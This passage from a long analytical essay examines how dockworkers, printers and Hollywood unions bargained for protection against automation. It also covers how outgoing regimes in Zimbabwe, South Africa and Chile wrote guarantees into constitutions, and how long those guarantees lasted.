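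Congress first enacted that requirement for five years and renewed it four times, most recently in 2006 for twenty-five years. In 2013, in a case brought by Shelby County, Alabama, the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places it covered. The Court said the formula rested on outdated evidence, though Black registration had risen partly because of the Act. Congress had not replaced the formula by late 2026, so the requirement remained law but applied almost nowhere. The Act's nationwide ban on racial discrimination in voting does not expire, but in 2021 the Court made it harder to use against ordinary voting rules. Louisiana no longer needs permission to change its voting rules, and voters who object have to sue, often after the new rules have taken effect.

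## Workers facing automation: American dockworkers and New York printers

American dockworkers and newspaper printers had more warning and much stronger unions than Black farm workers in the South, who never got to bargain over the mechanical cotton picker. Around 1960 they could still close a port or stop a newspaper, but they could see that machines would weaken that threat. Unloading a ship takes far fewer people when the cargo comes in containers instead of sacks and crates, and a computer can set a page of type without a printer. The unions eventually accepted the machines and asked in return for protection that would last even after their members' work was no longer needed.

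### What West Coast employers bought in 1960

Longshoremen on the Pacific coast, who load and unload ships, had won rules that limited the size of each load and made employers hire more men than some jobs needed. In 1957 their union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, informally decided to sell these rules while employers would still pay for them. It sold them in October 1960 by signing the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* with the employers' organisation, the Pacific Maritime Association.

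Employers could now change their methods and bring in labour-saving machines. They no longer had to hire unnecessary men or pay longshoremen to handle the same cargo twice, so a loaded pallet that arrived by truck could go straight on to the ship. The basic gang for general cargo was eight men, plus a boss in some ports. Employers had to add two to four more only when the men moved cargo by hand.

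The agreement also changed which terms applied while later disputes were unresolved. If the two sides could not agree on how many men a new machine needed, the employer could use its own number until an arbitrator decided, so a union that held out would be working on the employer's terms.

The longshoremen kept their safety rules and a ban on speeding up the work of individual men. They also kept an exclusive claim to certain jobs, such as sorting cargo on the dock. An employer could decide that nobody needed to sort it, but could not give the job to anyone else.

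### $29 million for the men already registered

In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund managed jointly with the union. With $1.5 million they had already set aside, this came to $29 million. One part of the fund would top up men's weekly pay if machines reduced their hours, but not if a decline in trade did. The other part would pay for benefits such as early pensions.

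The employers promised a sum of money rather than an income, so all benefits would shrink in proportion if the fund ran short. The workers also posted what Williamson calls a hostage, money they would lose if the union broke its side of the bargain. For each day of an unauthorised strike, employers could withhold up to $13,650, a full day's share of their yearly contribution.

Only longshoremen and clerks who were fully registered in 1960 could benefit from the fund. The ports also used partly registered "B men", who were not yet union members, when there was more work than the fully registered men could do. The B men and anyone who joined later got nothing, although they would all spend their careers under the looser rules that the union had accepted in exchange for the fund.

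Trade grew so quickly that nobody needed the guaranteed pay. When the agreement ended in 1966, the fully registered men shared the unused money, about $1,200 each. A second agreement continued the retirement benefits until 1971 but dropped the income guarantee. The employers kept their promise, but the union could still close every port on the coast, so this is weak evidence that the promise would have held without that leverage.

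### The strike of 1971

By 1971 shippers were packing containers in inland warehouses, where the longshoremen's claim to dock work did not apply, and some employers were hiring skilled crane drivers permanently instead of taking whomever the union's hiring hall sent. The union now wanted to replace the old fund with a guarantee of a full week's work or pay, and to win the right to pack and unpack containers.

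The union's members went on strike on 1 July 1971. They stayed out for a total of 134 days, with a break that autumn when a court ordered them back to work. The settlement in February 1972 included a weekly pay guarantee. The guarantee also covered B men, at half the hours, so some of the workers excluded in 1960 got protection after the union struck for it.

Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, concluded in a 1979 book on the 1960 plan that the longshoremen had suffered only a temporary setback, Air Freight News reports. Fairley was hardly neutral, having helped to negotiate the plan, but the men's later earnings support his conclusion. Full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). The weekly guarantee still exists, and the association may still reduce payments when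 money runs short, as it could in 1960.

The longshoremen did well mainly because they gave up their work rules but kept their ability to strike. A container port needs fewer workers than an old-fashioned one, but each worker can delay far more cargo. About 16,000 registered workers now handle the cargo at 29 ports.

### A dollar a ton on the Atlantic coast

A separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association, represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. It resisted smaller work gangs until 1964, when it accepted them after a strike. In return, according to Joshua Freeman's *Working-Class New York*, longshoremen who regularly reported for work would receive at least 1,600 hours' pay a year, even if there was nothing for them to do. A charge on each ton of cargo would cover the cost.

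This became known as the guaranteed annual income. Judge Mahoney explained in a later appeals court opinion that it topped up a worker's wages and government benefits, such as unemployment pay, to a fixed minimum. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor reported that the port's 11,065 dockworkers and cargo checkers averaged $24,029 in the year to September 1979, including the guarantee. That was about twice the average American wage.

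The guarantee lasted at least forty years, since the port's local contract for 2004 to 2010, NYSA-ILA (2004), still provided it. The workforce meanwhile fell from more than 35,000 in 1954 to about 3,200 in 2012. The commission, which policed the port until 2023 and often clashed with the union, complained in its *Annual Report 2011–2012* (2012) that men who had joined just before the guarantee began could collect pay for doing nothing. The West Coast union had avoided this problem by covering only men already registered.

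The Atlantic union's other device, a royalty on container cargo, has lasted even longer. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid $1 on each ton of container cargo that the union's members do not pack or unpack. They added a second dollar in 1971, which now pays for health care, and a third in 1977. All three continue under the *Master Contract* (2024) between the union and the employers' United States Maritime Alliance. Later charges bring the total to $5.60 a ton, up from the $5.45 listed for 2018 in Federal Maritime Commission records.

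A royalty of this kind grows as the technology that replaces the workers spreads. Suppose a port has 10,000 dockworkers and handles 1 million tons of container cargo a year. A royalty of $1 a ton pays each worker $100 a year. If traffic grows to 10 million tons and the workforce shrinks to 4,000, the same rate pays each worker $2,500. But the royalty is fixed in dollars, and the first one has lost about nine-tenths of its value to inflation.

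The royalty is also safer than a promise from a single company. Employers pay it into an irrevocable trust, and if a shipping line outside the alliance fails to pay, the firm that unloaded its ship owes the money. Workers have had less protection from the people running the local funds. The commission cited federal indictments alleging that union officials and others had taken money from the royalty fund for the Genovese crime family.

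The royalty began as compensation for lost work, but by 2012 the commission was calling it a year-end bonus. It has survived one contract after another, though dockworkers could have gone on strike each time to keep it. Its survival is therefore better evidence of the union's continuing strength than of how well the trust protects workers without bargaining power.

### Lifetime jobs for New York's printers

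New York's newspaper printers once had even more control over their work than the dockworkers. Their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, included the foremen and had a virtual veto over new machines, Freeman writes. After it struck for 114 days in 1962–63, the newspapers agreed to limit their use of punched tape that ran typesetting machines automatically, lay nobody off because of it, and share the savings.

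By 1974 the printers had lost much of that power. When printers at the Daily News began a slowdown, managers produced the paper without them and locked them out for 18 days. They still won an eleven-year contract with the News and the New York Times that guaranteed them jobs for life. It covered 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*, an entry on the website History of Information.

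In return, the newspapers could automate as much as they liked and leave jobs empty when printers retired or died. They could also scrap old work rules and ignore seniority when assigning work. To speed up departures, they offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire. They also gave each printer six months' paid leave, which reduced the number of idle printers. The printers approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, as Time's *The Press* reported.

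The publishers' reasons for offering so much are not obvious, since the News had just shown that it could manage without the printers. The Times was probably more vulnerable, because it still had 160 Linotype machines, which cast lines of type in hot metal, and used them until July 1978. A lifetime promise also costs less than it seems to if the workers are ageing and nobody will replace them. The publishers could avoid another long strike and let the wage bill shrink as printers retired.

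Composing rooms emptied within a few years. The 167 typesetters still at the News in late 1992 averaged 58½ years old, so a typical one had been about 40 when he got the guarantee. The News had honoured it for 18 years, long after the printers had lost the power to stop the presses and seven years after the contract's original term ended.

The courts probably had a lot to do with that. About ten years earlier, an appeals court had heard the case of printers whom another newspaper dismissed after a merger. In an opinion by Judge Merritt, it reversed a lower court's decision not to give full effect to their lifetime guarantee. A newspaper that could afford to pay damages therefore had little to gain by breaking such a guarantee.

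### What bankruptcy did to the guarantee

The printers had tried to protect themselves against a change of owner by requiring any buyer of the News to take over the guarantee. Maxwell Newspapers did so when it bought the paper. But the News had lost more than $100 million in ten years, and Maxwell was soon bankrupt. The likely buyer, Mortimer Zuckerman, refused to buy the paper unless he could escape the printers' contract.

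Suppose a newspaper dismissed a printer who was still owed $100 in guaranteed wages. A solvent newspaper would save nothing if a court awarded him the full amount. But the News was bankrupt, and its ordinary creditors could expect only 13 to 18 cents on the dollar. If the printer's claim ranked with theirs, the News could end its obligation to him by paying about $15.

American law makes this somewhat harder than the example suggests. Under a 1984 law, a bankrupt employer must first offer the union only the changes the company needs to survive. A judge can then cancel the contract if the union has refused the offer without good cause and fairness clearly favours cancelling.

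In October 1992 the union agreed to give up the lifetime guarantee and bargained over how quickly the 167 jobs would be cut. It first proposed keeping 108, falling to 40 by 2002, with cash and better pensions for those who left. The company offered 80 jobs, falling to 30, and would add five years to each retiring printer's age and service when calculating his pension. The two sides moved closer over the next few days. Late on the evening before the bankruptcy hearing, Zuckerman cut the final number to 15 and withdrew the pension offer.

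The bankruptcy judge cancelled the contract. In December, District Judge McKenna reversed that decision in *New York Typographical Union No. 6 v. Maxwell Newspapers, Inc.* (1992). He thought printers in or near their sixties had good cause to refuse a worse offer that arrived a few hours before the hearing.

The Second Circuit appeals court disagreed less than three weeks later, in *In re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992). It held that ten hours was long enough to answer an offer, and that the printers had given up too little. Between September 1990 and August 1992, the News had cut its managers by 58 percent and its press operators by 47 percent, but its typesetters by only 13 percent. The guarantee had protected the printers from cuts that other employees had to accept, and the court counted that against them. The judges also worried that the paper's 1,850 other employees would lose their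 jobs if it closed.

The union asked what a lifetime guarantee meant if nobody honoured it, and the court replied that perhaps "nothing is forever today". But the court allowed the cancellation only if the company kept its latest offers open, including the five extra years towards pensions, which Zuckerman had by then restored. The package was worth about $30 million, or roughly $180,000 for each printer.

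### Protecting members and protecting the occupation

The unions won several kinds of protection, which depended on different things:

| Protection | Who benefited | How long it lasted | What it depended on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Coast fund | Men fully registered in 1960 | To 1966, and in part to 1971 | Employers' payments into a joint fund |
| New York income guarantee | Eligible dockworkers, including some who joined just before it began | From 1964 to at least the 2004–10 contract | A charge on cargo, renewed with each contract |
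| Container royalty | Current dockworkers, including later entrants | Since 1960 | Container traffic and contract renewal |
| Printers' lifetime jobs | Printers employed in 1974 | 18 years at the Daily News | A solvent employer |
| Exclusive claim to dock work | Current and future dockworkers | Still in force in 2026 | The union's ability to strike |

A fund is the safest of these once the employer has paid the money in. An employer can withdraw a mere promise, as workers at the American Safety Razor factory in Brooklyn learned after the company decided in 1954 to move to Virginia. Freeman recounts that their union agreed to keep production going until the move in exchange for severance pay, early pensions and relocation costs. But the union kept campaigning against the move, and the company refused to put the deal in writing. Six hundred workers occupied the factory and then went on strike.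 The company withdrew all the payments and left. Six months after the factory closed, 74 percent of the workers the union surveyed were still unemployed.

The printers' guarantee and the 1960 fund protected people who already had jobs, but not anyone who might have wanted those jobs later, and future printers had no vote in 1974. Such a guarantee also weakens the union that has to defend it, because members who retire aren't replaced. The printers' national union survived only by merging with the much larger Communications Workers of America.

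New members inherit the container royalty and the exclusive claim to dock work, so they have their own reason to strike for them. Small states that joined the United States after 1787 had a similar reason to defend equal votes in the Senate. But most dock jobs in New York still disappeared while the contracts protecting that work were in force.

### Port contracts that run to 2028 and 2030

West Coast employers already have the right to automate their terminals. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) traces that right to their 2002 and 2008 contracts with the union. The current contract dates from 2023 and runs through 2028.

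The Atlantic and Gulf union won stricter limits on automation after a three-day strike in October 2024. Its six-year contract raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 and expires on 30 September 2030. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports that it covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports. New workers start at a much lower wage but reach the top rate after four qualifying years, so they do much better than the B men of 1960.

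The contract's terms are narrower than the "full protection against automation" that Harold Daggett, the union's president, said it provided. Until it expires, employers may not build a fully automated terminal, use fully automated equipment to handle containers or remotely operate the cranes that unload ships. "Fully automated" means without any human interaction, so a machine with one human operator does not count as fully automated. Employers may remotely operate the cranes that stack containers in the yard, but each crane must have at least one operator when the cranes are serving ships and trucks at the same time.

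The union can delay most other technology but not block it. An employer has to negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days, after which the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The whole process should take about seven months plus the hearing, and the employer has to wait until it ends. On the West Coast in 1960, by contrast, the employer could bring in the machine first and argue about jobs afterwards.

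An employer that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. A terminal that saved $15,000 a day by automating could pay the penalty and still keep $5,000 a day. But if the employer refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold its labour, which would cost a busy port far more than the penalty.

The ban on full automation also helps the union renew the ban. As long as terminals need human operators, the union can disrupt them by striking in 2030. The printers gave up this leverage in 1974, when they let the newspapers install machines that would make a strike harmless.

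### Film, television and newspapers

Screenwriters and actors used the same kind of leverage in 2023, when their strikes shut down most American film and television production for months. The writers' contract barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work, which could have reduced a human writer's pay or credit. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell them when any material they were given was AI-generated. Actors won the right to refuse the use of a digital copy of themselves and to be paid if they agreed. Studios also had to notify the actors' union and bargain with it before using a wholly synthetic performer in a role that a human would have played.

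These rules apply to new members as well as old ones, but they do not stop studios from making films with fewer people. They were also temporary, since the writers' contract expired on 1 May 2026 and the actors' on 30 June. Both unions had to bargain over AI again less than three years after their strikes.

When an American labour contract expires, the employer generally has to keep most of its terms while the two sides negotiate. If they reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can impose its final offer, and the union can usually strike. The East Coast dockworkers may have less protection than usual during these negotiations, because their bans on automation apply only "during the term" of the contract. Employers could argue that the bans end when the contract expires.

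Workers have little to bargain with once the employer no longer needs their labour. In March 2025 the last members of Pittsburgh's old typographical union were among the newspaper production workers who accepted buyouts to end a long strike. The company owed them no severance pay because their expired contracts did not provide for it, according to Pittsburgh Union Progress' *The strike is over for 3 Pittsburgh news production unions* (2025). They asked for health insurance but did not get it.

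In 1965, journalists at the New York Times went on strike for a veto over new equipment, which the printers already had, and returned to work after 25 days without winning it. Their union, which now represents nearly 1,500 staff, began negotiating a new contract in January 2026 (CWA News, 2026, *With The Focus On Artificial Intelligence Protections*). Its five main demands included protection against the misuse of AI and a guarantee that union members would continue to fill union jobs. If the Times agreed, the job guarantee would also cover people who held those jobs in the future, unlike the printers' lifetime guarantee at the same newspaper.

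## Outgoing rulers who wrote protections into constitutions: Zimbabwe, South Africa and Chile

Unlike a union whose contract expires, rulers who hand over power to an elected government can rarely bargain again. They command the army and the civil service until they leave, but afterwards they may be prosecuted for what they did in office or lose the wealth they gained from it. Many have tried to protect themselves by settling the next government's constitution before leaving.

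A holdover constitution is one that outlives the authoritarian regime that wrote it. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, counted 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006, and 80 of them (66 percent) began under a holdover constitution. Twenty-six of those 80 new democracies later annulled theirs. The book lists only twelve cases of major amendments that took power from the old elite.

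Constitutional change usually came late. The estimated rate of amendment or annulment rose by 156 percent after the former dictator died. An economic slump made change more likely only if he was dead. Albertus and Menaldo think that a living ex-dictator gives his old allies someone to rally around. His death also roughly coincides with the retirement of a generation of officers and ministers, so the effect may have little to do with him personally.

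### Did the constitutions keep dictators out of prison?

In their 2014 paper, Albertus and Menaldo looked at the last ruler before each of 113 transitions between 1875 and 2004, and recorded whether he was exiled, imprisoned or killed as punishment within a year of losing office. Of the 54 rulers whose successors inherited an authoritarian constitution, 5 were punished (9 percent), compared with 14 of the other 59 (24 percent). The paper gives 4 and 12 percent, but those are shares of all 113. An inherited authoritarian constitution lowered the chance of punishment by about 15 percentage points in the simplest statistical model, and by 19 points after allowing for the ruler's record in wars and international crises.

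A dictator strong enough to impose a constitution may also be strong enough to stay out of prison without one. To deal with this, Albertus and Menaldo used two instruments, factors that help a dictator leave a constitution behind but do not otherwise affect his fate. These were the age of the country's state institutions and whether its legislature had real power over the executive under the dictatorship. Going from the youngest states to the oldest raised the chance of a holdover constitution by 65 percentage points, and an effective legislature raised it by 21. The protective effect remained when they used only the variation in holdover constitutions that these two factors predicted.

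The estimated effect is implausibly large, however. The main version puts the fall in the chance of punishment at about 91 percentage points, and several others put it above 100, which is impossible. Old states with working legislatures probably also have courts and parties that are less inclined to jail a former president, whatever the constitution says. The paper's statistical check on the instruments would not detect a flaw that both instruments share. The simple comparison of 9 and 24 percent shows a smaller difference but is more reliable evidence.

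The one-year limit also leaves out later arrests and sentences. South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan, who left office in 1988, counts as unpunished although a court sentenced him to death in 1996 (he got a reprieve the next year). So does Augusto Pinochet of Chile, whom British police arrested eight years after he gave up the presidency.

A more basic objection is that the coding does not separate constitutions that dictators imposed from those they negotiated. A constitution counts as authoritarian if it was finished before the first free election, whether the rulers wrote it alone or negotiated it with the opposition. South Korea's ruling party agreed the 1987 constitution with the opposition after weeks of mass protest, yet it falls into the same category as one decreed by a junta. A negotiated guarantee may be more likely to last, because an opposition that helped to write the terms got something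 in return and may want to keep the bargain. If negotiated constitutions account for most of the effect, the findings provide little evidence on whether departing rulers can bind successors who never agreed to the terms.

The paper's list of rulers includes none from Zimbabwe or South Africa, presumably because the paper counts a country as democratic only if elections have changed the party in power. In both countries, the outgoing side had to negotiate.

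### Twenty seats for seven years

Whites made up about 3 percent of the population of Rhodesia, as Zimbabwe was then called, and their government had declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule. By 1979 the government could no longer win its war against the guerrillas. That autumn Britain brought the two sides together at Lancaster House in London. The guerrilla leaders, Robert Mugabe and Joshua Nkomo, expected to win any free election, so the whites' best chance of getting guarantees was before the vote.

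The Lancaster House constitution let white voters choose 20 of the 100 members of the lower house. It also limited the new government's power to acquire land. About 6,000 white farmers held around two-fifths of the country, including most of the best soil. Earlier governments had taken much of this land from Black families by force. The new government could buy farms from willing sellers, but it could compel a sale only in limited cases, mainly where land was under-used. It then had to pay the full price promptly, in money the owner could take abroad.

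Both protections had sunset clauses. For seven years, only a unanimous vote of the lower house could abolish the white seats, and for ten years the same rule applied to changing the property rights protections. A single white member could therefore block either change. Mugabe and Nkomo nearly left the talks over land, but stayed after Britain and the United States offered to help pay for land, without naming a sum.

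Mugabe's party won 57 of the other 80 seats in 1980 and kept to the terms. The white members could stop changes to the clauses that protected them but had little influence on anything else. In 1987, within months of the seven years ending, Parliament abolished their seats and filled the vacancies with the government's own nominees, several of whom were white.

The reserved seats had gone to a wealthy group whose members could leave. Civilians in the western provinces that supported Nkomo were in much greater danger but had no similar guarantee. Between 1983 and 1987, Mugabe's soldiers killed thousands of them, perhaps as many as 20,000.

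### The ten years after the land clause expired

The land clause expired in April 1990, and by the end of the year Parliament had amended the constitution to let the state take any farmland. Owners would now get "fair" payment within a reasonable time. Yet the government took few farms by force during the 1990s. By the late 1990s it had resettled about 70,000 families, fewer than half of the 162,000 it had promised in 1982.

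For ten years after their legal protection lapsed, the farmers' economic leverage protected them in much the same way. They grew most of the tobacco that earned Zimbabwe's foreign currency and employed several hundred thousand people, and foreign donors insisted that land be paid for.

That leverage failed in 2000. In February, voters rejected a new constitution that Mugabe had backed, and a new opposition party, which many white farmers supported, seemed like it might beat him. Within weeks, veterans of the independence war and other government supporters began occupying farms. In April, Parliament declared that Zimbabwe would pay only for buildings and other improvements, and that Britain owed the farmers for the land. When the Supreme Court ruled against the seizures, the government forced out the chief justice. A further amendment in 2005 made the listed farms state property and barred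 owners from challenging this in court. A few hundred of the about 4,500 white-owned commercial farms remained.

Breaking the old bargain badly damaged the economy, which shrank by about 40 percent over the following eight years as farm output collapsed. But ordinary Zimbabweans bore most of the harm, while Mugabe gained land for his supporters and stayed in office until 2017. The farmers had relied on the country's need for them, but they needed an arrangement under which whoever broke the bargain would suffer for it himself.

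An outside court did not help either. In 2008, a tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, the regional bloc, ruled that the seizures amounted to racial discrimination and that Zimbabwe owed compensation. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and in 2010 the region's leaders suspended the tribunal.

In 2020 the government agreed to pay the farmers $3.5 billion for improvements, but still nothing for the land. The first cash arrived in 2025, when the owners of 378 farms shared about $3.1 million, less than a thousandth of the total. They were to get the rest of their money in government bonds. By then the farmers had no way to make Zimbabwe pay, but the government wanted relief from its foreign debts, and its creditors had made compensation one of their conditions.

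The sunset clauses held for their full term. They helped whites who used the time to sell up and emigrate, as roughly half of the white population did in the first ten years. They were less use to those who meant to stay and farm, because the government could do as it liked once the clauses expired.

### South Africa's temporary guarantees

White South Africans, about 13 percent of the population, had more to bargain with. When the governing National Party began talks with Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) in 1990, it still had a powerful, undefeated army, and white people owned most of the economy. The ANC could make the country ungovernable but could not take power by force.

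The ANC's side proposed the sunset clause. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leading Communist in the alliance around Mandela, suggested sharing power for a fixed number of years and protecting the jobs of existing officials. He reasoned that soldiers and civil servants who feared dismissal could wreck a new government from inside. The interim constitution of 1993 included both ideas. Any party with 5 percent of the seats in the National Assembly could join the cabinet until 1999, and any party with 20 percent could name a deputy president. The National Party got 20.4 percent of the vote in 1994, just enough to make its leader, F. W. de Klerk, a deputy president.

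Albertus and Menaldo treat the settlement as a victory for the outgoing side, which they describe as having something close to a veto over the country's new institutions. They mention cabinets that decided by consensus and a white veto in local government. The national veto was weaker than they suggest, because the ANC's majority could outvote its partners. The constitution required ministers to act in a "consensus-seeking spirit", but also to remember the need for effective government. De Klerk's party shared the blame for decisions it could not stop, and it left the government in 1996, three years before its guarantee ran out.

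Job protection mattered more in practice, because the new government depended on the old officials to pay salaries, run courts and command troops. Many white officials gave up their protected jobs in the later 1990s in exchange for severance payments, a trade New York's printers also made.

### Principles that bound the drafters

In South Africa, the ANC wanted an elected assembly to write the permanent constitution, but the National Party feared what such an assembly would write. As a compromise, they agreed before the election on 34 principles, including basic rights, independent courts and real powers for the provinces. The assembly elected in 1994 would write the constitution, but the text could not take effect until a new Constitutional Court had certified that it followed the principles.

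The assembly needed a two-thirds majority to adopt the constitution, and the ANC was 15 votes short. But if the assembly deadlocked, the text could go to a referendum, where 60 percent would be enough, and the ANC had just won 62.7 percent in a national election. The constitutional principles gave the National Party better protection than the two-thirds rule because the assembly had no power to change them.

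In September 1996 the court refused to certify the text, partly because it gave the provinces substantially less power than the interim constitution had and did not protect the bill of rights well enough against amendment. The assembly made changes, and the court approved the new version in December. Mandela had appointed most of the judges, so the refusal was a real check by people the outgoing government did not control.

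Certification also ended the guarantee that the 34 principles had provided. Once the court had approved the constitution, nobody could challenge it for breaking the principles, and later parliaments could amend it through its own procedures. Amending the bill of rights required the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces.

Property was one of the protected rights. The 1996 clause forbids the state to take property arbitrarily and requires compensation when it expropriates. The amount must be "just and equitable", which means weighing the market price against factors such as how the owner's family acquired the land and how much the state had spent on it. Land reform counts as a public interest. White owners thus got a promise, with no expiry date, that the state would follow the law and pay something, though not necessarily the full price that Zimbabwe's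 farmers had been promised for ten years.

### Holding public services hostage

In *Federal Institutions and the Democratic Transition* (2008), Robert Inman and Daniel Rubinfeld offered a different account of why white South Africans could trust the settlement. In their model, a poor majority controls the national government, which sets taxes. A richer minority controls at least one province, and the provinces run schools, clinics and other services that poor people rely on. If the majority taxes the rich too heavily, the minority can retaliate by letting its province's services for the poor deteriorate.

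Suppose the majority gets 100 a year with moderate taxes and good services. If the government suddenly raises taxes, the majority gets 115 that year because the province has not yet responded. The province then neglects its poor residents, and the majority gets 95 a year even with the extra revenue. The majority therefore gains 15 once and loses 5 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses have a present value of 45, so the government leaves taxes alone. With a factor of 0.7, their present value is less than 12, so it raises them. The bargain holds in this example only if the factor is above 0.75, so the majority must be willing to wait. The province must also gain from the bargain, and it does if heavy taxes would cost its richer residents more than they could save by neglecting services.

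Inman and Rubinfeld fitted the model to South Africa's economy at the time of the transition and found that the bargain could last for plausible levels of patience. Albertus and Menaldo adopt this "hostage" account and give the Western Cape, which the National Party won in 1994, as an example of an elite-run province.

Under this arrangement, the minority can impose the penalty year after year without an army, a requirement that most of the guarantees in Zimbabwe did not meet. The arrangement is also ugly, because while Williamson's hostage was an asset that the promiser put up, the hostage here is the schooling and health care of poor people, most of whom had only just got the vote.

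The model does not easily explain the years after 2004. The ANC won 279 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly that year, 12 more than two-thirds, and its members led all nine provinces until 2009. During that time, white voters had no province they could use as a threat, and the ANC could have rewritten the property clause without votes from any other party. It did not do so, and it did not attempt anything close to confiscation. The provinces had little leverage in any case, because nearly all their money came from the national government, which took over the payment of pensions and child grants in 2006.

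The ANC must have had other, economic reasons for restraint. Companies could move their money abroad and lenders could charge more, and by then some of the party's leading figures had large business interests of their own. White South Africans had lost political power, but they still had much of the capital and many of the skills that the economy relied on. The property clause has therefore remained in place after the loss of the votes and soldiers that won it, while the economic leverage behind them has also remained.

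### What was left by 2026

The power-sharing and the job guarantees ended in the 1990s, and the special rules for local councils soon after. The Constitutional Court, the provinces and the property clause remain. The most serious attempt to change the property clause came in December 2021, when the ANC proposed an amendment stating that compensation could be zero. It got 204 votes, short of the 267 needed for a two-thirds majority, so the clause continued to protect white landowners. A smaller party helped defeat the amendment because it wanted land reform to go much further, with the state taking custody of all land.

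The government then pursued the same aim by ordinary law. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Expropriation Act in January 2025. It replaces a 1975 law and allows the state to pay nothing where that is just and equitable, which may include cases where an owner has abandoned the land or is holding it only until the price rises. Owners can dispute the amount in court. The Democratic Alliance, which draws most white votes and had joined the ANC in a coalition government in 2024, asked the courts to strike the law down. Within weeks of the signing, President Donald Trump cited the act when he cut American aid to South Africa.

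The Act is much milder than what Zimbabwe did in 2000, since courts still decide what the state pays. But it shows how a legislature that cannot amend the clause's promise of "just and equitable" compensation can still try to narrow the right by defining those words.

### Pinochet's senators

General Pinochet took power in Chile in a coup in 1973, and his government killed or "disappeared" more than 3,000 people. Voters approved his constitution in a 1980 plebiscite held without electoral rolls or a free press. It would have let him rule until 1997 if he had won another plebiscite in 1988, but he lost. Before leaving office, he accepted 54 amendments agreed with the opposition. The constitution was therefore partly negotiated by the time democracy returned in 1990, although it is often treated as the standard example of an imposed one.

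The provisions that survived the negotiation still strongly favoured the right. Nine senators were appointed, four of them as former commanders of the armed forces and the police. The centre-left coalition won 22 of the 38 elected seats in 1989, but the appointees brought the Senate to 47 members, so the coalition could not pass a law without other senators' votes.

The electoral system also favored the right. Each district elected two members, and the leading list won both seats only if it got twice as many votes as the next. If one list got 60 percent and the other 35, each won one seat, because the first needed 70 percent to take both. A party alliance with just over a third of the vote could therefore count on one of the two seats in nearly every district. Changing the system required a three-fifths vote in each house, and the right could block that with the seats the system gave it.

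Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998, and the president could not dismiss him. He had warned that the rule of law would be over if anyone touched his men. Investigators were looking into payments to his son both in December 1990, when he confined troops to barracks on alert, and in May 1993, when soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace. The constitution and the threat of another coup reinforced each other, so it is impossible to say which of them protected him.

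### How the protections came apart

When Pinochet left the army in 1998, he took the Senate seat that the constitution entitled him to hold for life. That October, while he was recovering from surgery in London, British police arrested him on a warrant from a Spanish judge, who was not bound by Chile's constitution. Britain sent him home in 2000 on health grounds, but by then Chilean judges had grown bolder and had begun to rule that a 1978 amnesty did not cover the disappearances of people who were still missing, since a kidnapping continues until someone finds the victim. The Supreme Court stripped Pinochet of his immunity that August. He died in 2006, under indictment but never convicted.

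Chile abolished its appointed Senate seats in 2005. Albertus and Menaldo list that reform as the country's first major change to the constitution in favour of the majority, fifteen years after the return to democracy. It also restored the president's power to dismiss military commanders. The reform needed the right's votes, and the right had good reason to support it because the appointed seats, which had protected Pinochet's allies, were about to benefit their opponents. The constitution reserved the seats for holders of certain offices rather than for named people, and the centre-left had held the presidency since 1990, so the next set of appointed senators would probably have leaned its way. One of its former presidents, Eduardo Frei, already had a seat for life, and the sitting president, Ricardo Lagos, would have been entitled to one when he left office in 2006.

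The electoral system lasted ten years longer. In 2015 a few defectors from the right helped Congress replace it with a more proportional one. The reform enlarged the lower house from 120 members to 155 and the Senate from 38 to 50, so most sitting members could vote for it without expecting to lose their seats.

### Two rejected constitutions

By then most of the explicitly military clauses had gone. Critics still objected to what was left, especially the strong protection for private providers of pensions, schools and health care, and the large majorities needed to change many laws. After huge protests in 2019, nearly every party agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the constitution. In October 2020, 78 percent voted to replace it.

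The convention that wrote the first draft needed a two-thirds vote to approve each clause. The right won only 37 of its 155 seats, too few to block a clause, and the left wrote a long text that promised many social rights and recognised Chile as a state of several nations. In September 2022, 62 percent of voters rejected it. Right-wing parties dominated the body that wrote a second draft, which 56 percent of voters rejected in December 2023. Pinochet's constitution, heavily amended, was still in force in 2026.

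No one was keeping Chile's constitution in place by force, and even its legal protections had weakened after Congress lowered the majority needed for amendments to four-sevenths in 2022. Albertus and Menaldo suggest that such constitutions last partly because their opponents struggle to form a broad coalition. Chile fits this well, since four-fifths of voters wanted a different constitution but disagreed about what it should be. The difficulty of uniting opponents offers some reassurance to a party that fears losing power, but it protects whatever is in the text and cannot be tailored to particular people.

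### Who paid for the bargain

These devices protected some rights everyone should have, such as a fair trial and freedom from being driven out because of one's race. They also protected, often through the same clauses, land taken by conquest, fortunes made under apartheid and men who had ordered torture.

The case for accepting such terms is that the alternative may be war. A dictator who cannot trust any promise of safety has little reason to leave. Albertus and Menaldo cite Muammar Gaddafi, who fought on in Libya in 2011 despite calls to go into exile. They say the conflict killed 30,000 people. In South Africa, political violence killed around 14,000 people between 1990 and 1994 even with negotiations under way, and a failed settlement could have led to far more deaths. Mandela was frank with his supporters about the limits of the settlement, telling crowds during the 1994 campaign that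 their lives would not change dramatically after the election, except that they would have more self-respect and be citizens in their own country.

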